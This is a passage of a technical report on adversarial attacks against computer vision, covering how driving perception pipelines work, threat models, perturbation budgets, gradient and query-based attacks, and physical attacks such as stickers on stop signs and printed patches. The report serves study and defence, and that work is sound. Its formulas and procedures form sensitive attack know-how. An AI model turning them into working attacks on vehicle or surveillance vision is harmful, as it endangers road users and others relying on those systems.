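# Adversarial attacks on computer vision and what they do to systems built from modules

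## How vision systems are built and attacked

An adversarial attack on computer vision deliberately alters an image, or the scene in front of a camera, so that a vision model gives a wrong output. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. It can be a photograph with every pixel changed too slightly to notice, or a real stop sign with printed stickers on it. A person can still recognize the photograph or sign that the model gets wrong. Cars, drones, surveillance cameras and face-recognition gates act on these models' output, often without anyone checking it first.

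Most vision systems are chains of modules rather than single models. A module is a separately built or trained part with a defined input and output, and an interface is the point where one module's output becomes another's input. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) reviewed 237 papers in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* and point out that a detector's output in such systems goes straight into planning and control, with little human oversight or redundancy. An error in one module may therefore affect many later ones, though the next module may also correct or ignore it.

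### One frame, from camera to brakes

In a self-driving car, software crops and shrinks each camera frame before a neural network receives it. On the small platforms tested in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026), the camera delivers 30 frames a second at 640×480 pixels. The software keeps the bottom half of each frame, resizes it to 224×224 and rescales the color values, so the network receives about a sixth as many pixels as the camera recorded. These platforms can discard the upper half because they only follow a road; a car that has to read signs needs the upper half too. The network has 33 milliseconds to process each frame, and the motor command must follow within 100 milliseconds of capture to keep the steering stable.

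The resized image then goes to an object detector. A classifier gives a whole image one label, while a detector predicts labels and bounding boxes together (Chakrabarty, 2026, *YOLO26*), so it must determine whether an object is present and where, as well as what it is. The detector in *You Only Look Once* (2015), the first of the widely used YOLO family, does this in a single pass. The network divides the image into a grid, and each cell predicts several boxes and a probability for every class of object. Each box has a confidence score, which combines the probability that the box contains an object with how well the box fits it. The detector multiplies this score by the cell's class probabilities, so a box with confidence 0.8 in a cell that gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9 scores 0.72 for that class. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify them,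 which is usually slower and more accurate.

Software then discards the boxes with low scores. In the open-source driving system Autoware, the default laser-based detector keeps objects that score at least 0.35, and a camera-only detector keeps those that score at least 0.2, according to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*. To hide an object, an attacker only has to push its score below the detector's threshold.

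The surviving boxes still include duplicates, since neighboring cells often propose boxes for the same sign. The usual remedy is non-maximum suppression, a short loop that *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) gives in full:

1. Sort the boxes by score.
2. Keep the top one and delete every other box that overlaps it too much.
3. Repeat with whatever remains.

Non-maximum suppression measures the overlap between two boxes by intersection over union, the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100×100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 20, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their overlap is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector discards the box with the lower confidence score. This step takes longer when there are more boxes, which attacks on timing can exploit. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Ultralytics YOLO26*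 that most convolutional detectors still depend on it. Their own detector doesn't need it because they train it to output one box per object.

A detector of this kind processes each frame independently, and the tracker keeps a record of objects from one frame to the next. Autoware's tracker predicts where each known object should be, matches new detections to those predictions, and updates the matched objects. It also drops old objects and starts new ones, and its rules for doing so largely determine how many frames an attacker has to corrupt. It publishes its list of objects ten times a second, and if one detector's result is missing, it publishes the predicted positions.

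Sensor fusion combines several sensors into one estimate of the scene. In Autoware, much of this happens inside the tracker, which accepts up to twelve streams of detections from cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Engineers set how much the tracker relies on each stream. For instance, it may start tracking a new object from a cluster of laser points, but it does not rely on that cluster's size or orientation. Other designs feed camera and LiDAR data into one network before detection. In either design, LiDAR can confirm that a stop sign is a flat plate on a pole, but reading the plate depends mostly on the camera.

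The remaining modules decide and act. In Baidu's open-source system Apollo, prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning computes a path through space and time, and control turns the path into throttle and brake commands. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, assembled a similar chain to study stop signs, using a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and conventional controllers. At 30 miles per hour, their car needs about 15 meters to brake, and it travels about 45 centimeters between frames if the camera takes 30 a second. Their measurements begin 45 meters from the sign, so the camera takes about 67 frames before the car reaches the last point at which it can still stop. The chain is also a loop, because each brake command changes what the next frame will show.

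A second common design joins a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of vectors. A small connecting layer converts these into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes image and text together to produce an answer. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues list several such models built for driving, including DriveVLM and CarLLaVA. *ReasonBreak* (2026) examines attacks on vision-language-action models, which output a trajectory along with written reasoning. Such a system may have no list of boxes and no tracker for an engineer to inspect, but there is still an interface between its encoder and language model. Autoware's *Architecture design* describes a mixed system that puts AI planning next to the older rule-based stack, with a selector meant to check candidate trajectories and pick one, though the selector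 does not run yet in version 2.0.0.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

The simplest goal of an attack is a wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses which wrong label the system gives, and in an untargeted one, any wrong label will do. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) defines two further goals for attacks on detectors. A hiding attack makes a real object go undetected, and an appearing attack makes the detector report an object that is not there. To hide a stop sign, the attacker can lower either the confidence of its box or the probability of its class. This is hard because the attack has to work on most frames as the sign grows in the image and the angle and light change, while an attack on a classifier often has to work on only one still picture.

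Attacks can also aim to slow a vision system down. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called SlowTrack, which fills the image with fake boxes so that detection and tracking take longer. It hardly matters what objects the boxes are supposed to contain, because the danger comes from the car's estimate of the road being out of date.

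Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the model's parameters and can calculate which way to change each pixel to increase the model's error. In a black-box attack, they don't have the parameters, but they can send the model many images and study its answers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates attackers who receive the model's confidence scores from those who receive only the final label, and reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers without the parameters can also use transfer, in which they build a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and rely on the result also working against the real target.

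Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues examined 21 papers on attacks that made a vehicle fail as a whole. Most assumed full knowledge of the model but almost no knowledge of the rest of the vehicle, and only four attacked a model without inside knowledge of it. Many of the attacks are therefore less realistic than they first look, unless the model leaks or the attacker can build a close substitute. But since the attacks required so little knowledge of the rest of the vehicle, a manufacturer gains little by keeping that part secret. White-box tests are useful even when they are unrealistic because, as NIST explains, they show how a system holds up against the worst case.

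Attacks also differ in where the attacker can intervene. An attacker with file access changes pixel values after the camera has recorded them. This is a natural assumption for a website that accepts uploads but an odd one for a car, because someone who can rewrite frames inside a car's computer can often rewrite the steering command as well. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the steering command in one of their tests, using almost no computation. File-level attacks on driving models are therefore mostly a way to test the model.

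An attacker with access only to the physical scene has to print, paint or project something that still works when a camera captures it. Zhao and colleagues tested theirs at distances from 1 to 25 meters and at angles of up to 60 degrees to either side. Attacks on the sensor fall between physical and digital attacks. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes GhostStripe, which exploits the way many cameras record an image row by row. Light-emitting diodes put stripes across a traffic sign in the captured image, but a person looking at the sign doesn't see them.

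Some attackers act even earlier by planting corrupted examples in the training data. This is called poisoning, and it is a large field with its own methods and defenses. This report covers evasion, NIST's term for attacks that alter the input to a trained model.

### How much the attacker may change

With no limit on the changes, an attacker could simply paste in a different picture. Researchers therefore state a perturbation budget, and for pixel changes they usually state it as a norm, a way of expressing the size of a change as one number. Suppose that a tiny gray image has four pixels with brightness 100, 150, 200 and 50, on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker changes them to 103, 150, 196 and 50. The differences are 3, 0, −4 and 0, and the three common norms come out as follows:

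- L0 counts the changed pixels: 2.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any one pixel: 4.

This attack fits within an L∞ budget of 4 but not a budget of 3. Under a budget of ε, the attacker may use any altered image x′ = x + δ in which no entry of δ is larger than ε in either direction.

The choice of norm determines which attacks are allowed. An L∞ budget of 8, a common choice in research, lets the attacker change all 50,176 pixels of a 224×224 image, each by an amount that people rarely notice. An adversarial patch is a visible, localized pattern whose pixels the attacker may choose freely. A patch of 50×50 pixels covers only 5 percent of the same image, but inside it a pixel can go from black to white. That exceeds the L∞ budget of 8, while the faint change to every pixel exceeds any budget that limits the area to 5 percent.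 A claim that a model is robust therefore means little unless the budget is stated.

*DetectorGuard* (2021) writes a patch attack as x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ x″. The mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, x″ holds the attacker's pattern, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The patch must be small enough for a person to recognize the object, but it doesn't have to touch the object. Attacks on detectors have succeeded with a patch far from the target object.

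### When the model fails and when the car fails

An attack succeeds at the model level when the model gives the wrong output, which researchers usually count frame by frame. It succeeds at the system level when the whole system does the wrong thing. For the stop sign, Wang and colleagues measure model-level success as the share of frames in which the detector misses the sign, and system-level success as the share of runs in which the car crosses the stop line.

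The second number is harder to get. *AD²* (2026) distinguishes open-loop tests, which run a system on recorded drives, from closed-loop tests, in which the system's decisions change what happens next. An open-loop test cannot show an attack making a car miss a stop line, because the car's movements are already fixed in the recording. In closed-loop tests, a simulated car drifts a little even without an attack. *ReasonBreak* therefore subtracts the drift of an unattacked run and counts a success only if the average excess stays above a threshold over a stretch of consecutive steps.

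An attack that succeeds in most frames may still fail against the whole system. Suppose that an attack hides the stop sign in nine frames out of ten, at random. Over the 67 frames in which the car can still react, the detector will find the sign about seven times. Those scattered detections may or may not be enough for the tracker to register a sign, depending on its settings. An attack that hides the sign in far fewer frames could do more damage if those frames come in one unbroken run just before the braking point.

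So for any attack and any design, we need to find out when a module's error becomes the system's error. The literature is mixed. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues warn that fusion and trajectory planning can amplify a mistake in perception, while Wang and colleagues found that attacks that hid the stop sign in as many as 71 percent of frames never made their simulated car run it. The 21 papers in the taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues don't show how common either outcome is, because the reviewers excluded papers that reported no system-level failure.

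## 2013 to 2018: From invisible pixel changes to printed objects

In 2013 two groups showed that an attacker can compute a small change to an input that makes a trained model give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, worked with AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. They altered photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, and it labeled the altered versions "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which is less than two steps out of 255. A person can hardly tell the two versions apart.

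They set up the attack as an optimization problem. Given an image x with m pixel values, a classifier f and a wrong label l, find the smallest change r that produces that label:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. Nobody has an efficient exact method for solving this problem when f is a deep network, so they minimized c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) instead. The loss is low when the network gives x + r the label l, and c sets the weight on the size of the change. They searched over c until they found a small change that still produced the label.

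Researchers had assumed that a network that classifies new photographs well would also correctly classify slightly altered versions of photographs it already gets right. Random noise seemed to confirm this. On MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise that the digits were hardly readable, and the network still classified 51 percent of them correctly. Changes they computed to cause errors were about a sixteenth as large and brought accuracy to zero, which showed that the network tolerated large changes in most directions but almost no change in a few.

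The other group came from computer security, where spammers and malware writers had been adapting to filters for years. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented at a conference in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked classifiers that compute a score and label the input malicious if the score is above zero. Their attack moves the input a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, pulls it back if it has moved too far from the original, and repeats until the score stops falling. They used it to make a digit classifier read a "3" as a "7", and to disguise malicious PDF files. The PDF detector counted keywords, which the attacker could add but not remove. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier, which decides by a weighted sum of the counts.

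In the PDF test, neural networks at first looked much safer only because their score was nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so the attack had no slope to follow and stopped. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file toward known harmless files, the attack worked. Several later defenses also left attacks without a usable slope but did not remove the underlying weakness.

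### Three ways to follow the gradient

The search used by Szegedy and colleagues was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the cost that training tries to reduce, θ stands for the model's parameters, y is the correct label, and ε is the L∞ budget. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry for each pixel value, which tells the attacker whether raising that value would increase the cost. The procedure is short:

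1. Run the image through the network and compute the cost for the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient with respect to the pixels by backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses for the parameters.
3. Add ε to every pixel value whose gradient is positive and subtract ε where it is negative.
4. Clip the values to the valid range.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, this produced an error rate of 87 percent at ε = 0.1, and the network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97 percent. But the method assumes that the gradient at the starting image remains a good guide over the whole step, and on ImageNet it often doesn't. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports an error rate of 63 to 69 percent for budgets from 2 to 32 out of 255, so increasing the budget sixteenfold made little difference to the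 error rate.

The remedy is to take many small steps and compute the gradient afresh each time. This is projected gradient descent, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

L is again the cost, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point inside the budget. For an L∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel value. Suppose a pixel starts at 100, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. Four upward steps take it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, and the projection puts it back at 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the pixel can come down again, which the one-step method doesn't allow. Attackers usually begin from a random point inside the budget and run the procedure several times.

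Such a search may not find the worst image within the budget, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at different altered images but with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better. The evidence is good for small images and for networks with informative gradients, a narrower range than their description of the attack as "universal" might suggest.

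Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem around. Projected gradient descent fixes the budget and looks for the largest error, while their attack fixes the wrong label t and looks for the smallest change:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, before it converts scores into probabilities. If "stop sign" scores 9 and the target "speed limit" scores 4, f is 5, and it falls to zero when the two scores are equal. With κ = 0, f stops falling there. With κ = 3, the attack continues until the target leads by 3, which gives a more confident error. The tanh expression always lies between −1 and 1, so every value of w gives a valid pixel and the attack needs no clipping. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c, with 10,000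 optimization steps for each, to find the smallest that still produced the target label.

Carlini and Wagner chose raw scores after comparing seven versions of f. The best version produced changes about a third the size of those from the worst, which was the cost function that earlier work had recommended. On Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet network, the fast gradient sign method reached a randomly chosen target label for 2 percent of images. Repeated small steps reached it for 99 percent, and their attack reached it for all of them. The attack could give an image any label by changing only the lowest bit of its pixel values, and it took at most a few minutes per image.

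### Attacks without the model's parameters

All three methods need the gradient, and therefore the parameters. The earliest way around this was transfer, which means using adversarial examples made for one network against another. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 MNIST images into two halves and trained networks on each. Examples made for one network had a weak effect on a network trained on the other half, causing an error rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes by about two thirds, the error rate rose to 43 percent, while noise of that size caused only 2.7 percent. The enlarged examples caused an error rate of 98 percent in a network with a different number of units but the same training images. The transfer rate therefore depends a great deal on the size of the changes and on how alike the two models are,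 and a single figure for "transferability" is of little use without both.

The error rate also depends on which network the examples were made for. At the original size, examples made for the smaller network caused a 26 percent error rate in the larger one, while examples made for the larger network caused a 6 percent error rate in the smaller one.

Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute model on only 100 PDF files, which they labeled by querying the target classifier, and their attacks succeeded almost as often as with full knowledge of the target. The approach also works on models without gradients. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field's first ten years, describes using a smooth substitute to attack decision trees and random forests.

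Query-based attacks do without a substitute and estimate the gradient from the target's own answers. The basic idea is to nudge one pixel value up and down by a small amount h and compare the resulting costs:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where eᵢ changes only the i-th pixel value. This takes two queries per value, so one full gradient for a 224×224 color image takes 301,056 queries. Chen and colleagues (2017), whose attack ZOO was an early example for deep networks, reduced the cost by updating a small random batch of pixel values at a time. Other attacks measure the slope along random directions that change all pixels together. If the target returns only a label, there is no cost to compare, but the attacker can start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move it toward the original, keeping a step only if the label stays wrong. Improvements of this kind explain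 how attackers got down to the figure of fewer than 1,000 queries that NIST reports.

A thousand queries to an online service may cost a few dollars. To query a car on the road, an attacker would have to print a new object each time and wait for the car to drive past, so a query attack is realistic only if the attacker owns the same model of car or can run its vision software on a test bench.

The attacks described so far compute a new change for every image, which is difficult with video at 30 frames a second. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that an attacker can compute one fixed pattern in advance that fools a network on most images, without knowing which images it will be added to. The procedure goes through a set of training images. Whenever the current pattern fails on one, it computes the smallest addition that would push that image over the decision boundary, adds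 it to the pattern, and shrinks the result to fit the budget. With an L∞ budget of 10 out of 255, such patterns changed the label of roughly 78 to 94 percent of new images, depending on the network, and they also carried over to other networks.

### Why small changes have large effects

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the explanation that most people learn first, and it rests on simple arithmetic. Take a model that computes its score as a weighted sum of the inputs. A color image of 224×224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Let the average size of a weight be 0.01, and let the attacker change every input by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. If each change has the same sign as its weight, all the effects add up:

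150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the model converts its score into a probability with the logistic function, a shift of 5.9 can take it from 5 percent to 95 percent. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so if all the weights have size 0.01, the typical shift is about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller. This explains the contrast that Szegedy and colleagues had found between noise and attack, and the explanation doesn't depend on anything peculiar to deep networks.

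Real networks aren't weighted sums, but they may behave enough like one near a given image for the same reasoning to apply. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they do, because designers deliberately make networks nearly linear so that they are easier to train. The success of their one-step attack is evidence of this near-linearity. So is Carlini and Wagner's finding that the raw score of the target class rose almost linearly as they moved in a straight line from an image to its adversarial version.

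If different networks all approximate the same linear classifier, an attack that transfers between them should cause the same mistakes in each. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep network and compared its errors with those of two simpler models. When a linear classifier and the deep network were both wrong, they chose the same label 85 percent of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near stored examples, the figure was 54 percent. That is still far above chance with ten digits, so something other than linearity must contribute.

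There is also direct evidence against the strict form of the theory. Many networks are built from linear pieces, and the strict form requires an image and its adversarial version to lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) refuted this by computing where the pieces begin and end and finding that the two images lie on different ones. The line between the images even crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction. A looser version of the theory is still possible, because the network's output can bend slightly many times along the line and still rise steadily, which is all that the arithmetic above requires.

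*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) proposed a geometric alternative. Natural photographs occupy a thin region of the space of possible images. Training fixes the decision boundary within that region but barely constrains it elsewhere. The boundary may therefore tilt until it lies close to the photographs. It still separates them correctly, but a small change in a direction in which photographs hardly ever vary is enough to move an image across it. On this account, adversarial examples depend on the angle of the boundary. High dimension alone isn't enough to produce them, because a larger image also gives the model more evidence for the right answer.

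Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed a third kind of explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that images contain faint patterns, which they called non-robust features, that people don't notice but that predict the label in ordinary photographs. Networks learn these patterns because training rewards anything that helps predict the label. On this account, an attack works by replacing one faint pattern with another.

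In their main experiment, they altered each CIFAR-10 image slightly so that a network gave it a randomly chosen label, then recorded that label as correct. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabeled, with a dog labeled "cat" and a ship labeled "frog". They trained a new network on it from scratch and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. It classified 63 percent correctly, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. The only link between the images and the labels in the training set was the adversarial change, so those changes must have carried information about real cats and frogs. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial changes exploit arbitrary flaws of one network. It also explains transfer well, because networks trained on similar photographs find the same faint patterns.

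The patterns may be less alien than they sound. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes that attacks on several networks made to images. The parts that differed between networks canceled out, leaving shapes that people can recognize, such as the outline of a frog, in what had looked like noise.

Predictive features can't be the full explanation either. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, trained one network on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and another with randomly shuffled ones. The shuffled labels had nothing to do with the images, so the second network had no predictive features to learn and could only memorize. Yet it was easier to attack. This suggests that geometry also matters, meaning how a network divides up the space of images regardless of what it has learned.

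Fort's main result is an estimate of how finely it divides that space. A multi-attack is one change P that, added to many different images at once, gives each of them its own chosen label. With 224×224 images and a standard network that has 1,000 classes, Fort found such changes for about 160 images at a time, with success on every one. The count of regions follows from a simple model:

1. Suppose that N separate regions, each with a confident label, surround every image, and that the arrangement differs from one image to the next.
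2. A random change then gives one image its chosen label with probability 1/C, where C is the number of classes, and gives n images their chosen labels with probability (1/C)ⁿ.
3. For a suitable change to exist, N must be at least about Cⁿ.

With C = 1,000 and n = 100, this gives N ≈ 10³⁰⁰, which Fort states more loosely as 10 to a power on the order of 100. No defense can find and repair that many regions one at a time. The estimate is rough because it treats the regions around different images as unrelated. The pixel changes were also well above the usual limit of 8 out of 255, so some of these regions lie farther from the original images than most attacks allow.

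Later evidence suggests that adversarial examples form large, connected regions, although Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that they are scattered like the rational numbers, rare but close to every point. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an image usually stays misclassified as the attack is made stronger in the same direction. Fort built a change that made a model classify a picture of a bird as "nematode" at every strength from 1 to about 160 times the original.

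Theorists are still working on the geometric explanation. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concludes that small adversarial changes can fool most networks of the type that most vision systems have used. If so, better training data alone is unlikely to solve the problem. This result can't explain why separately trained networks share the same weak points, which the account by Ilyas and colleagues explains better. The two explanations are probably more compatible than their authors suggested. Geometry can explain why small changes are enough, and learned features can explain which changes work and why they transfer between networks.

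### Through a printer and a camera

Until 2016, researchers attacked neural networks by writing altered pixel values directly into an image file. They had good reason to think these attacks would fail outside the computer, because printers get colors slightly wrong, cameras add noise and blur, and the changes were often smaller than either error.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested this in about the plainest way possible. They attacked Inception v3 with full knowledge of its parameters and printed the results on an office printer, next to the unaltered originals. Then they photographed the pages by hand with a phone, under ordinary indoor light. Square codes in the corners of each page let software find the pictures and crop them. They did nothing to prepare the attacks for the camera. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images, and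 these are the results for a budget of 16 out of 255:

| Attack | Accuracy on the digital files | Accuracy on the photographs | Successful attacks undone by printing and photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Repeated small steps | 28% | 49% | 40% |
| Repeated small steps toward the least likely label | 1% | 60% | 72% |

Accuracy on photographs of the unaltered pictures was between 71 and 80 percent. The crudest attack kept almost all of its effect, while the attack that was strongest in the computer lost most of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps find precise combinations of pixel values, which blur and noise destroy. Separate tests on digital files supported this explanation. Changes in brightness and contrast undid few attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80 or 90 percent of those made with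 repeated steps. When the attacker could select images that already worked well in the computer, 95 percent of the one-step attacks still worked when photographed. Some of the prints also worked on a phone app with a different model, so a printed attack can also transfer between models.

How much survives still depends on the equipment and the attack. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with an iPhone 13 Pro and budgets from 2 to 16. Printing destroyed the ordinary attacks, including the one-step attack that had worked so well in 2016. The study then computed the loss on the printed and photographed image and applied the resulting gradient directly to the digital file, ignoring the printing and photographing in between. In many cases accuracy fell to zero. These attacks worked poorly on the original digital files because the optimization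 had fitted them to the camera.

An attacker who doesn't need to be invisible can change an image more freely. Sharif and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition network mistake the wearer for someone else. The frames covered about 6.5 percent of the face image, and the colors within that area could be anything. They optimized each pattern over several photographs of the wearer so that it would tolerate small head movements. They also penalized abrupt changes between neighboring pixels, which a camera would blur, and colors that the printer couldn't reproduce. One male researcher passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88 percent of the images. Success rates ranged from 16 to 100 percent across pairs of people. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, point out that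 the photographs showed the face from a single frontal viewpoint, which is much more typical of an access gate than of a street.

The most serious objection to physical attacks concerned viewpoint. In July 2017 Lu, Sibai and colleagues published *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. They photographed printed adversarial pictures, including stop signs, from many distances and angles, and the networks classified most of the photographs correctly. They argued that an attack depends on fine detail, which changes as the object grows in the image. A car might misread an altered sign for a few meters of its approach and read it correctly the rest of the way. They left open whether anyone could build an object that fools a network from most viewpoints. If nobody could, adversarial examples might have little practical effect.

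They were right about the attacks that existed. But those attacks had been optimized for one fixed image, and within the same month Athalye and colleagues showed what happens when the attacker optimizes for many views together. Their method is called expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations t, such as rotations, changes of light and camera noise, and maximizes the average result over all of them:

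maximize over x′: E_{t∼T} [ log P(yₜ | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

The first term is the log-probability of the target label yₜ after the transformation. The second keeps the altered object looking like the original by penalizing the difference between them in LAB, a color space in which distances roughly match the differences people notice. λ sets the weight of this penalty. The attacker can't compute the average over transformations exactly, so each optimization step draws a batch of random transformations, applies them, and follows the gradient averaged over the batch. For solid objects, the transformation is a rendering, in which software paints the pattern x′ onto a three-dimensional model and draws the model from a random angle. The attacker then computes how each pixel of the drawing depends on the pattern.

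Athalye and colleagues first tried flat images, with rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, changes of scale, shifts and noise. Over 1,000 images with random target labels, the classifier gave the target label in 96 percent of the transformed views. For 200 combinations of simulated objects and target labels, the average was 83 percent. Then they 3D-printed a turtle meant to pass as a rifle and a baseball meant to pass as an espresso, adding errors in the printer's colors to the transformations, and took 100 photographs of each while moving around it:

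| Object | Target label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle ("rifle") | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball ("espresso") | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception v3 classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. When it didn't label the altered turtle as the target class, it often gave a similar label, such as "revolver" or "holster".

This settled the question of existence that Lu and colleagues had raised, but it did less to settle the question about cars. The simulated camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, which changes an object's apparent size by a fifth. A stop sign triples in apparent size between 45 meters away and the 15 meters at which the car studied by Wang and colleagues must start to brake. Covering a wider range of views also generally requires a larger and more visible change, as Athalye and colleagues note, and the method does not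 guarantee success for views outside the chosen distribution. It was still useful enough that others quickly adopted it, first for adversarial patches. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes a later attack, D2P, that combines the method with a simulation of the printing process. D2P's designers photographed their prints every 15 degrees from −60 to 60.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues aimed directly at road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, which also first appeared in July 2017. Their attack, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, solves

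minimize over δ: λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + E_{xᵢ∼X} [ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) ]

The mask M confines the pattern δ to chosen parts of the sign, so that it can pass for stickers or graffiti. NPS is the penalty that Sharif and colleagues had introduced for unprintable colors. The last term is the loss for the target label y*, averaged over a set X of images of the sign, including real photographs from different distances and angles. Tᵢ warps the pattern to match the sign's position in each image. To place the stickers, the researchers first ran the attack over the whole sign with a penalty that favors changing few pixels, then put the mask where the strongest changes gathered.

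A few black and white stickers on a real stop sign caused their classifier for American road signs to label it "speed limit 45" in every photograph of a stationary test. They then filmed the sign from a car, starting about 75 meters away and driving at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8 percent of those frames. This was a direct reply to the claim that a moving viewpoint defeats the attack, and it covered the range of distances that the turtle experiment had not. The method's main drawback is the labor it requires. Athalye and colleagues point out that the attacker has to take and prepare many photographs for each object, and that the method has no obvious extension to solid shapes.

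Lu and colleagues responded a few months later in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images from the RP2 experiment, and both found the stop sign. RP2 had attacked a classifier that received the sign already cropped from the frame and resized. They argued that cropping and resizing remove most of the variation in distance and angle that an attack on a detector has to withstand. The disagreement was partly about which module the attacker has to defeat, because fooling a sign classifier was little evidence that the same attack would fool the detector in front of it.

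The word "currently" in their title was justified, because in 2018 Zhao and colleagues fooled detectors with attacks optimized against detectors from the start. Fooling a detector does not establish that a car would drive past the sign, and researchers tested this for RP2 only when they retested it inside a complete driving system.

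## 2017 onward: Patches, several patches at once and conflicting regions

Sharif and colleagues had to fit their eyeglass frames to one face, and Eykholt and colleagues their stickers to one kind of sign. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) removed this limit in *Adversarial Patch* by no longer trying to make the attack hard to notice. They printed a colorful sticker and laid it on a table beside a banana. VGG16, a standard ImageNet classifier, labeled the scene "banana" with 97 percent confidence before the sticker was added and "toaster" with 99 percent confidence afterward. The attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance, so one person can compute such a patch and others can download and print it.

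### One pattern for any scene

To make the patch p, the attacker solves

p̂ = argmax over p: E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here ŷ is the target label, and A pastes the patch into photograph x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. This is expectation over transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle, except that the average now also runs over photographs and locations. One round of the optimization goes as follows:

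1. Draw a batch of random photographs, with a random location, rotation and size for each.
2. Paste the current patch into all of them.
3. Compute how each pixel of the patch affects the log-probability of "toaster", averaged over the batch.
4. Change the patch accordingly, and leave the photographs alone.

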